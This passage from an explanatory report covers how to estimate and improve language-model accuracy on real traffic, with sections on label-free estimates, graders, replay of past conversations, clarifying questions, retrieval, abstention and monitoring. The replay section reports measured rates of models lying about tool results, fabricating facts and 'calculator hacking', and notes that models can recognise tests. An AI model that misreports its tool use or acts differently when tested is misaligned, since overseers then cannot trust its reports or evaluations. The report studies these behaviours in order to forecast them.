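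Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the benchmark has 1,000 prompts, only 50 of them are specialist, and each counts 14 times. The usual measure of effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 101, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 101 equally weighted prompts.

The method also can't give weight to inputs that are missing from the benchmark. If no benchmark prompt uses ward shorthand, the estimate leaves out shorthand, however common it is in the traffic. And the method assumes that specialist prompts in the benchmark are as hard as those in the traffic. In the example they weren't, and the true accuracy was 59.1%. Concept shift causes a similar error, because the benchmark's stored answers are then wrong for the customer.

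### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods need no human labels for the traffic. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer. They found that when image classifiers' accuracy on one data source is linearly related to their accuracy on another, their agreement is too, and the two lines are nearly the same. Measuring agreement doesn't require the right answers, so the agreement line can stand in for the accuracy line.

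Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of benchmark questions and 80% of the traffic, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. Leaving aside the rescaling, the line through these points is

value on traffic = 1.5 × value on benchmark − 55

so a model with 85% accuracy on the benchmark should have about 72.5% on the traffic.

An accuracy estimate based on agreement between models will be too high if the models misread an input in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. For free-text replies, a person or another model must also decide whether two replies give the same answer.

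Methods based on a model's confidence have the same weakness. One common approach sets a confidence threshold so that the share of benchmark answers above it equals the model's benchmark accuracy. If the model gets 90% of the benchmark right, 90% of its benchmark answers exceed the threshold. The estimated accuracy on deployed inputs is the share of answers to those inputs that exceed the same threshold. But a model that misreads a question may be as confident as one that understands it, so answers to misread questions can exceed the threshold and count as correct.

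Label-free estimates may not even show which slices are hardest. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) found that these estimates often ranked datasets inconsistently, even when they correlated well with accuracy overall. A sudden fall in agreement or confidence is still a good reason to label some inputs, but high agreement doesn't make labelling unnecessary.

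### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

An automatic grader, usually another language model, can score thousands of replies cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct it:

estimate = grader's score on all replies + (human score − grader's score) on the labelled replies

Suppose the grader passes 74% of 10,000 replies. Specialists label a random sample of 400 and find 62% right, while the grader passes 75% of the same 400. The grader's pass rate is 13 points too high on the sample, so the estimated accuracy on all 10,000 replies is 74 − 13 = 61%.

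The margin depends on how often the grader and the specialists disagree. Suppose that, out of all replies, the grader passes 14% that the specialists mark wrong and fails 1% that they mark right. The margin is then 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the human labels alone. Reaching 3.7 points with only human labels would take about 670 labels.

A grader can misread a message the same way the model does and approve a misdirected reply. Suppose it passes 87% of the replies, including 26% that the specialists mark wrong. A customer who relied on the grader alone would report 87%. With the correction, the estimate returns to 62%, but the margin is 4.5 points, so the 10,000 automatic grades have added almost no precision. A bad grader therefore does little harm as long as specialists label a random sample of the same replies and decide for themselves what each sender meant.

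According to Hardt, when the model being tested is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. He also notes that model graders favour their own answers. On 30 industrial scenarios, Patel and colleagues report that a model grader's reliability was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while human experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82.

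### Replaying past conversations through a new model

Before a release, a developer has no traffic for the new model, but it has conversations with the previous one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company uses those conversations to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results.

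To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automatic audit checks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders based on GPT-5 count the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same graders score real conversations with the model, and the researchers compare the resulting rates with the forecast.

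The method forecast rates of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about a tool's results, rather than accuracy. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so it probably missed much specialist use.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts before the release. They revised the forecasts afterwards, once they had made the simulation more realistic but before they looked at the outcomes. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

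| Type of misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The forecast rate of this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Across all the releases studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

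The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for tests made from prompts that had caused problems before. The cases come from three releases and include only disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the other tests got two.

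With no minimum size of change, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. Part of the remaining gap comes from extremist content, where the older tests found no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Without those three cases, the scores for large changes are 9 and 7 out of 10.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

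Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so that the prompts matched and any difference came from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation and not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a firm replaying its own messages through an updated model, since the prompts may change little between versions. The result doesn't show that benchmark prompts can replace the firm's own.

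Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's private logs, so the researchers also ran the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Even with these older prompts, the simulation was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, versus 50% for guessing.

Another advantage of replay over ordinary tests is that the model is less likely to recognise it as a test and change its behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

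OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, for example, probably won't appear in a sample of a million. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, although in early experiments the researchers found little benefit from simulating more.

Tools are harder to replay than text because a website or a set of files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the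 original session, the matching code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

A firm could adapt the method to estimate accuracy by replaying its own logs and having specialists label the replies. The intended questions the specialists wrote down for one model would still apply to the next, so they would only have to check the new replies.

### Checking that the drop is real

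A low result can come from the software around the model or from the scoring. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes a debugging test on which Claude Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. A new safety filter had sent anything that looked like security work to a different model, and the test scored each of those tasks as zero. Only three of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5. Three perfect scores out of 12 would average 25, so the model may have done about as well as before on the tasks it received.

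An evaluator can detect replies from an unintended model or version by recording which one wrote each reply, and can then score the intended model's replies separately. The other replies still count towards the accuracy of the service, because users receive them, but they aren't evidence about the intended model.

Truncation can be harder to notice because many benchmark prompts are too short for the deployed system to cut off. Sending them through that system, as suggested earlier, may therefore not reveal truncation, so it helps to also send real inputs both through the system and outside it. The figures below are invented.

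| | Sent straight to the model | Sent through the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Real inputs | 75% | 62% |

Here the deployed system doesn't affect accuracy on benchmark prompts but lowers it by 13 points on real inputs, perhaps because it cuts off the ends of long notes. Only the 15-point drop from 90% to 75% could come from the inputs themselves.

A specialist can check the scoring by regrading a random sample of replies, including some that the scorer marked right. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points to wrong reference answers and tests that assume requirements not stated in the task. He argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, hidden requirements, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

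The published score may also come from a different setup. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often give few details of the prompts, tools and sampling behind their results. Running the benchmark in your own setup is therefore worthwhile before you compare its score with accuracy on your own traffic. If a published 90% comes out as 80% in your setup, ten points of the apparent drop are not caused by your users' inputs.

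## How to reduce the loss and what each remedy has been shown to do

A remedy helps only if it matches the cause of the errors. Defining a term doesn't help a model that lacks the facts, and extra documents may not help one that misread the question. It makes sense to check what caused a sample of wrong answers before choosing a remedy.

### Definitions in the prompt, with and without checks

If stating a definition corrects the answer, the simplest remedy is to include that definition in every relevant prompt. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 reporting questions about an invented group of car dealers. The model should have answered 82 of them with a database query and refused or questioned the other 18.

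Pillai compared four systems. The first received only the database schema, and the second received descriptions of the tables that best matched the question's keywords. The third received the company's approved definitions, for example that service revenue covers only closed, retail, posted work at active dealers. The full system, GROUND, received these definitions plus approved ways to join tables, conventions for dates and vague terms, and a rule on which dealers' data the user may see. A program then checked each query against these rules before running it and sent any violations back to the model for up to three revisions.

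Pillai repeated the test with 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety complaints, using correct queries written by hand.

| What the model received | Right, invented dealers | Right, real data | Broke the access rule, invented dealers | Broke the access rule, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 65% | 78% | 33% |
| Matching table descriptions | 0% | 62% | 53% | 25% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% | 35% | 33% |
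| GROUND | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the first column come from the test's design, since nobody could guess the company's filters from a schema. Definitions alone added 50 points on that test, but only about one more right answer on the real data.

Pillai argues that definitions improve accuracy but only enforcement protects restricted data. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the system with definitions alone never received the access rule. GROUND got about 37 more of the 82 queries right than that system did, but most of the gain came from its longer prompt. It revised only nine queries, so its checks can explain at most nine of the 37. The checks do add a guarantee that queries follow the rules. Across four models and repeated runs on the real data, GROUND never broke the access rule or left out a required filter, although the scoring used the same checks as the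 system.

GROUND made weaker models safer but not more accurate. On 40 harder questions about the vehicle data, it scored 86% with Opus 4.8, compared with an average of 50% for the two systems without definitions. With GPT-5.2 it scored 60% compared with 61%, and with Llama 3.3 70B, 25% compared with 32%. On the dealer questions, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system and took 1.3 times as long.

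These gains are far larger than the 14.6 points Claude Code gained from the relevant business rules in EntSQL. One likely reason is that GROUND's definitions contain the exact formula for each metric and its invented database has only 11 tables. The model can copy much of the query from the definitions, whereas in EntSQL it still had to write long queries itself.

A useful glossary also covers how the data is stored. An early version of GROUND returned nothing for the fourth quarter because it searched for "Q4 2025" and the database stored "2025-Q4". Adding a date convention fixed this.

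A glossary can also cause the opposite error, much as extra medical training led one model to label ordinary words as jargon. If the glossary lists mitral stenosis as the only meaning of MS, the model will misread a note about a heart patient who has multiple sclerosis. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) recommends giving the model every candidate expansion with its definition, so that it can use the context to choose. People who know the terms should check the entries, because Ejaz and colleagues found that models reject many correct definitions.

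### What clarifying questions gain and cost

When a user leaves out a detail that only they know, the system has to ask for it. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, found that even benchmark questions often lack details, classifying between 16% and over 50% of the questions in several common benchmarks as underspecified. Accuracy rose when they rewrote these questions to include the missing details, but they wrote the new versions to fit the reference answers, so the gain is an upper limit on what clarification could achieve.

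In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how much clarifying questions improved accuracy and how many of the questions were unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.8 could question a simulated user before writing database queries for 171 vague requests, which were missing an average of 3.6 details each.

| Instruction to the agent | Average questions asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 22.8% |
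| Ask two questions | about 2 | 64.9% |
| Ask as many as you like | 2.3 | 74.3% |
| Settle every question on a written list | 4.2 | 81.3% |
| Ask ten questions | about 9.5 | 88.9% |

Of the roughly 9.5 questions in the last row, 4.8 concerned the missing details, 2.9 details that didn't matter, and the user couldn't answer the other 1.8, so about half were needless. When the agent could ask freely, it averaged slightly more than two questions but did much better than with a fixed two, probably because it could save its questions for the vaguer requests.

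In Li and colleagues' own method, PlanPool, the agent keeps a written list of its questions and can't submit a query until it has asked or deliberately dropped each one. Without this rule, the agent often planned useful questions and then failed to ask them. But on a second set of 225 requests, the agent asked an average of 3.6 questions with PlanPool and 2.0 without it, and its accuracy was 67.1% in both cases.

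The accuracy figures also included some lucky guesses. On the first set, the free agent answered 40.4% of the requests correctly while leaving at least one missing detail unresolved, so a user who meant something else would have received a wrong answer.

These gains are probably larger than a firm would see. Li and colleagues kept only the 171 of 300 requests that the agent could solve once it had every clarification. The simulated user was also another copy of Claude, which doesn't lose patience with repeated questions as a person might. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the replies filled the prompt with irrelevant material.

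The right number of clarifying questions depends on how serious an error would be. *CLARA* (2026) tested a system for questions about cancer genetics that interrupted users needlessly on 13 queries but never missed a clarification that would have changed the result. A machine-learning alternative interrupted much less and missed one. Thirteen needless interruptions may be acceptable in cancer research but too many for a shop's chatbot.

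The system can sometimes avoid the extra turn. In the training data for *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), the reply gives a short answer for each meaning if there are two or three, lists the meanings if there are about four to eight, and asks an open question if there are more. The cardiologist's message about MS would get one sentence on each disease.

Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people prepared answers to everyday problems such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. People accepted these faulty answers unchanged 52% of the time after clarifying questions and 39% without them. Those who had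 been asked questions also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average compared with 81.

If those rates applied elsewhere, clarifying questions would have to cut the number of wrong answers by more than a quarter for users to accept fewer of them, since 39/52 is 0.75. Li and colleagues' results easily meet that condition. The questions could still do harm where they barely improve the answers. People were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the answer that the questions had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%).

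### Retrieval after a misreading

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt. It suits a model that understands the question but lacks the facts, though the evidence is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, outside knowledge corrected only about a fifth of small models' confabulations, while naming the right tables for the model roughly doubled accuracy in BEAVER.

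If the model has misread the question, retrieval can make the error worse, because the search may return good sources about the wrong subject. Suppose a cardiologist writes "MS" to mean mitral stenosis, but the model favours multiple sclerosis by 4 to 1 and searches for "multiple sclerosis pregnancy". If the retrieved passages fit multiple sclerosis 50 times better than mitral stenosis, the odds rise to 200 to 1.

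*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that search several times. One wrong link between two facts can direct all the later searches towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested the effect of adding model-generated keywords to searches. On highly ambiguous web searches, keywords from Llama 3 8B improved the ranking of the first ten results. But the share of relevant documents among the first 100 fell by 17.4 points, from 58.8% to 41.4%, compared with a fall of 4.6 points for less ambiguous searches. Checking only the top results would have missed this loss. The added keywords helped to find documents about popular meanings but not about rarer ones. The models tested are old, and newer ones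 may add better keywords.

Changes of wording can also make a search fail. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people reword questions without changing the meaning. In one setting, the accuracy of a system that wrote its own searches fell from 59.2% to 43.4%.

Having a model rewrite every query can make retrieval worse. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting lowered retrieval quality by 9.0% on financial questions, where the rewritten queries shared fewer words with the relevant documents, but raised it by 5.1% on a small set of questions about COVID.

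Retrieval can leave out essential information too. In Pillai's test on invented dealers, the system that received only matching table descriptions wrote queries that ran 65% of the time, compared with 95% for the system with the whole schema. The retrieval system also rejected several answerable questions because it couldn't find the metric.

It is therefore better to settle what a question means before searching. The system can expand abbreviations from a glossary, or run a separate search for each plausible reading and show the user all the results. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) found that using background text to rewrite a question improved accuracy more than placing the same text before the original question, even when the text didn't contain the answer. If pasting in a correct passage fixes the answer, as in the earlier diagnosis, the search was at fault.

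### Declining to answer

A system should decline inputs it cannot answer reliably, which researchers call abstention. A common method withholds answers when the model's confidence is low, but this does not catch misdirected answers that the model gives with high confidence.

In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) proposes a design that doesn't depend on confidence. A language model talks with the user to collect details such as the product, place and date. A conventional program then looks for a matching question in an approved set. If it finds one, the system shows the user the full question, such as "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?", and asks whether that is what they meant. Fixed code builds the query and the database calculates the figure only after the user agrees. The language model may help word the reply, but it can't influence the figure. If no approved question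 matches, the system asks for more details or suggests questions it can answer.

The design is based on a system Wu led at Apple. Sales staff used it for about two years, with a few thousand approved question templates. In one of Wu's examples, a user asks for sales at premium-tier and standard stores together. Some stores belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count them twice. A model that writes its own queries might add them anyway and return a plausible number, whereas Wu's system prompts the user to take one group at a time.

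The restricted system covers fewer questions, because it can't answer a new kind until somebody writes a template for it, even if a language model could have answered correctly. Wu says the design is wrong for an analyst investigating something unusual in the data, because the analyst's questions are new each time and she can read the queries herself. As an invented example, suppose an open system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, while a restricted one answers 68 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines 30. The restricted system gives 17 fewer right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 17/13, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

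Wu gives no accuracy figures and acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the central claim, that visible refusals serve users better than fluent errors. A template with a mistake in it gives a wrong number every time. Users may also agree to a question without reading it properly, and Zheng and colleagues' results make that a serious concern.

Telling a model to decline is more flexible but less reliable. GROUND's prompt told the model to refuse requests for metrics that the company hadn't defined, but on the harder questions, Opus 4.8 still invented a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs.

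### Fine-tuning on domain data

Fine-tuning can work very well when the model is trained on the same task it will perform in use. The SQL model described earlier, trained specifically to write queries, beat the human score on a corrected version of BIRD. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to judge when to ask for clarification. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear.

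In the medical failure, by contrast, the training covered medicine in general, but the test was whether a model could tell jargon from ordinary language. That mismatch is probably the main difference from the successes. More text about a subject can make a model favour specialist meanings in every context, while examples of the task can show it when each meaning applies. The successes don't prove this, because the models, training methods and tests all differed. They also come from benchmarks, so they don't show that fine-tuning works on one firm's private terms.

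Wu's team fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of questions paired with the queries their approved-question system had produced. The model became usable on common types of question, and improving the data helped more than changing the model. They never deployed it, because its wrong answers looked just like its right ones.

A firm that fine-tunes a model should test it on inputs from people whose messages weren't in the training data. The test should cover jargon and also ordinary words in specialist messages, to check whether the model now misreads those words as jargon. If the firm's definitions change often, a glossary is easier to update than a trained model.

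### Monitoring by slice after release

A remedy can stop working when users, terms or software change, and the overall score may not show it. Suppose a hospital chatbot receives 10,000 messages a month, 300 of them in ward shorthand. If one ward adopts a new form with unfamiliar abbreviations while an update slightly improves the other answers, accuracy on the shorthand messages could fall without lowering the overall score.

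| | Share of messages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 97% | 90% | 91% |
| Ward shorthand | 3% | 80% | 40% |
| All messages | 100% | 89.7% | 89.5% |

The overall score falls by 0.2 points, but wrong answers to messages in shorthand rise from 60 a month to 180. A random sample of 400 messages would miss this, because its margin of error is about 3 points and it would contain only about 12 messages in shorthand. Labelling 50 shorthand messages before and after the change would reveal it, because accuracy on them falls by 40 points and the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points.

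Singh (2026), in *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization*, reports a milder real case from a company's inventory system. Accuracy was 94.3% overall, 96.1% on questions that needed two tables, and 89.2% on those that needed four or more. Answers reused from earlier, nearly identical questions were right 98.7% of the time, compared with 91.4% for answers written from scratch. More repeated questions could therefore raise overall accuracy without any improvement on new ones.

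Some signals are easy to track daily in each slice, including the slice's share of traffic, how often users rephrase or correct a request, and how often the system answers, asks for clarification or declines. Wu regrets not counting those last three outcomes from the start. A rise in refusals may mean that users have begun to ask for something new. Specialists still need to label a sample, because these signals don't reveal misdirected answers that users accept.

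How often to relabel depends on how many errors the firm can tolerate before it notices them. In the hospital example, the new form causes 120 extra wrong answers a month, so about 360 could get through before a quarterly check. Monthly checks make sense for dangerous or fast-changing slices, and less frequent ones for stable, low-risk slices.

A firm should run a new evaluation, without waiting for the next scheduled check, whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the glossary or the search system. It should also run one when a new group of users arrives, an important definition changes, or a slice of the traffic grows enough to change which model is best. In the first section's example, the best model changed when specialist prompts passed 17% of the traffic.

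If a slice's accuracy falls by more than its margin of error, that is also a reason to investigate, but the firm should label a second sample before acting. With 20 slices and 95% margins, about one slice per round will look different by chance.

It also helps to test the model on a fixed set of labelled inputs alongside each new sample. If accuracy falls on the fixed set, the model or the software around it has changed. If accuracy falls only on new messages, the inputs have probably changed, and the wrong answers need a fresh diagnosis. The fixed set's labels need updating whenever the firm changes a definition, or the scorer will mark correct replies wrong.
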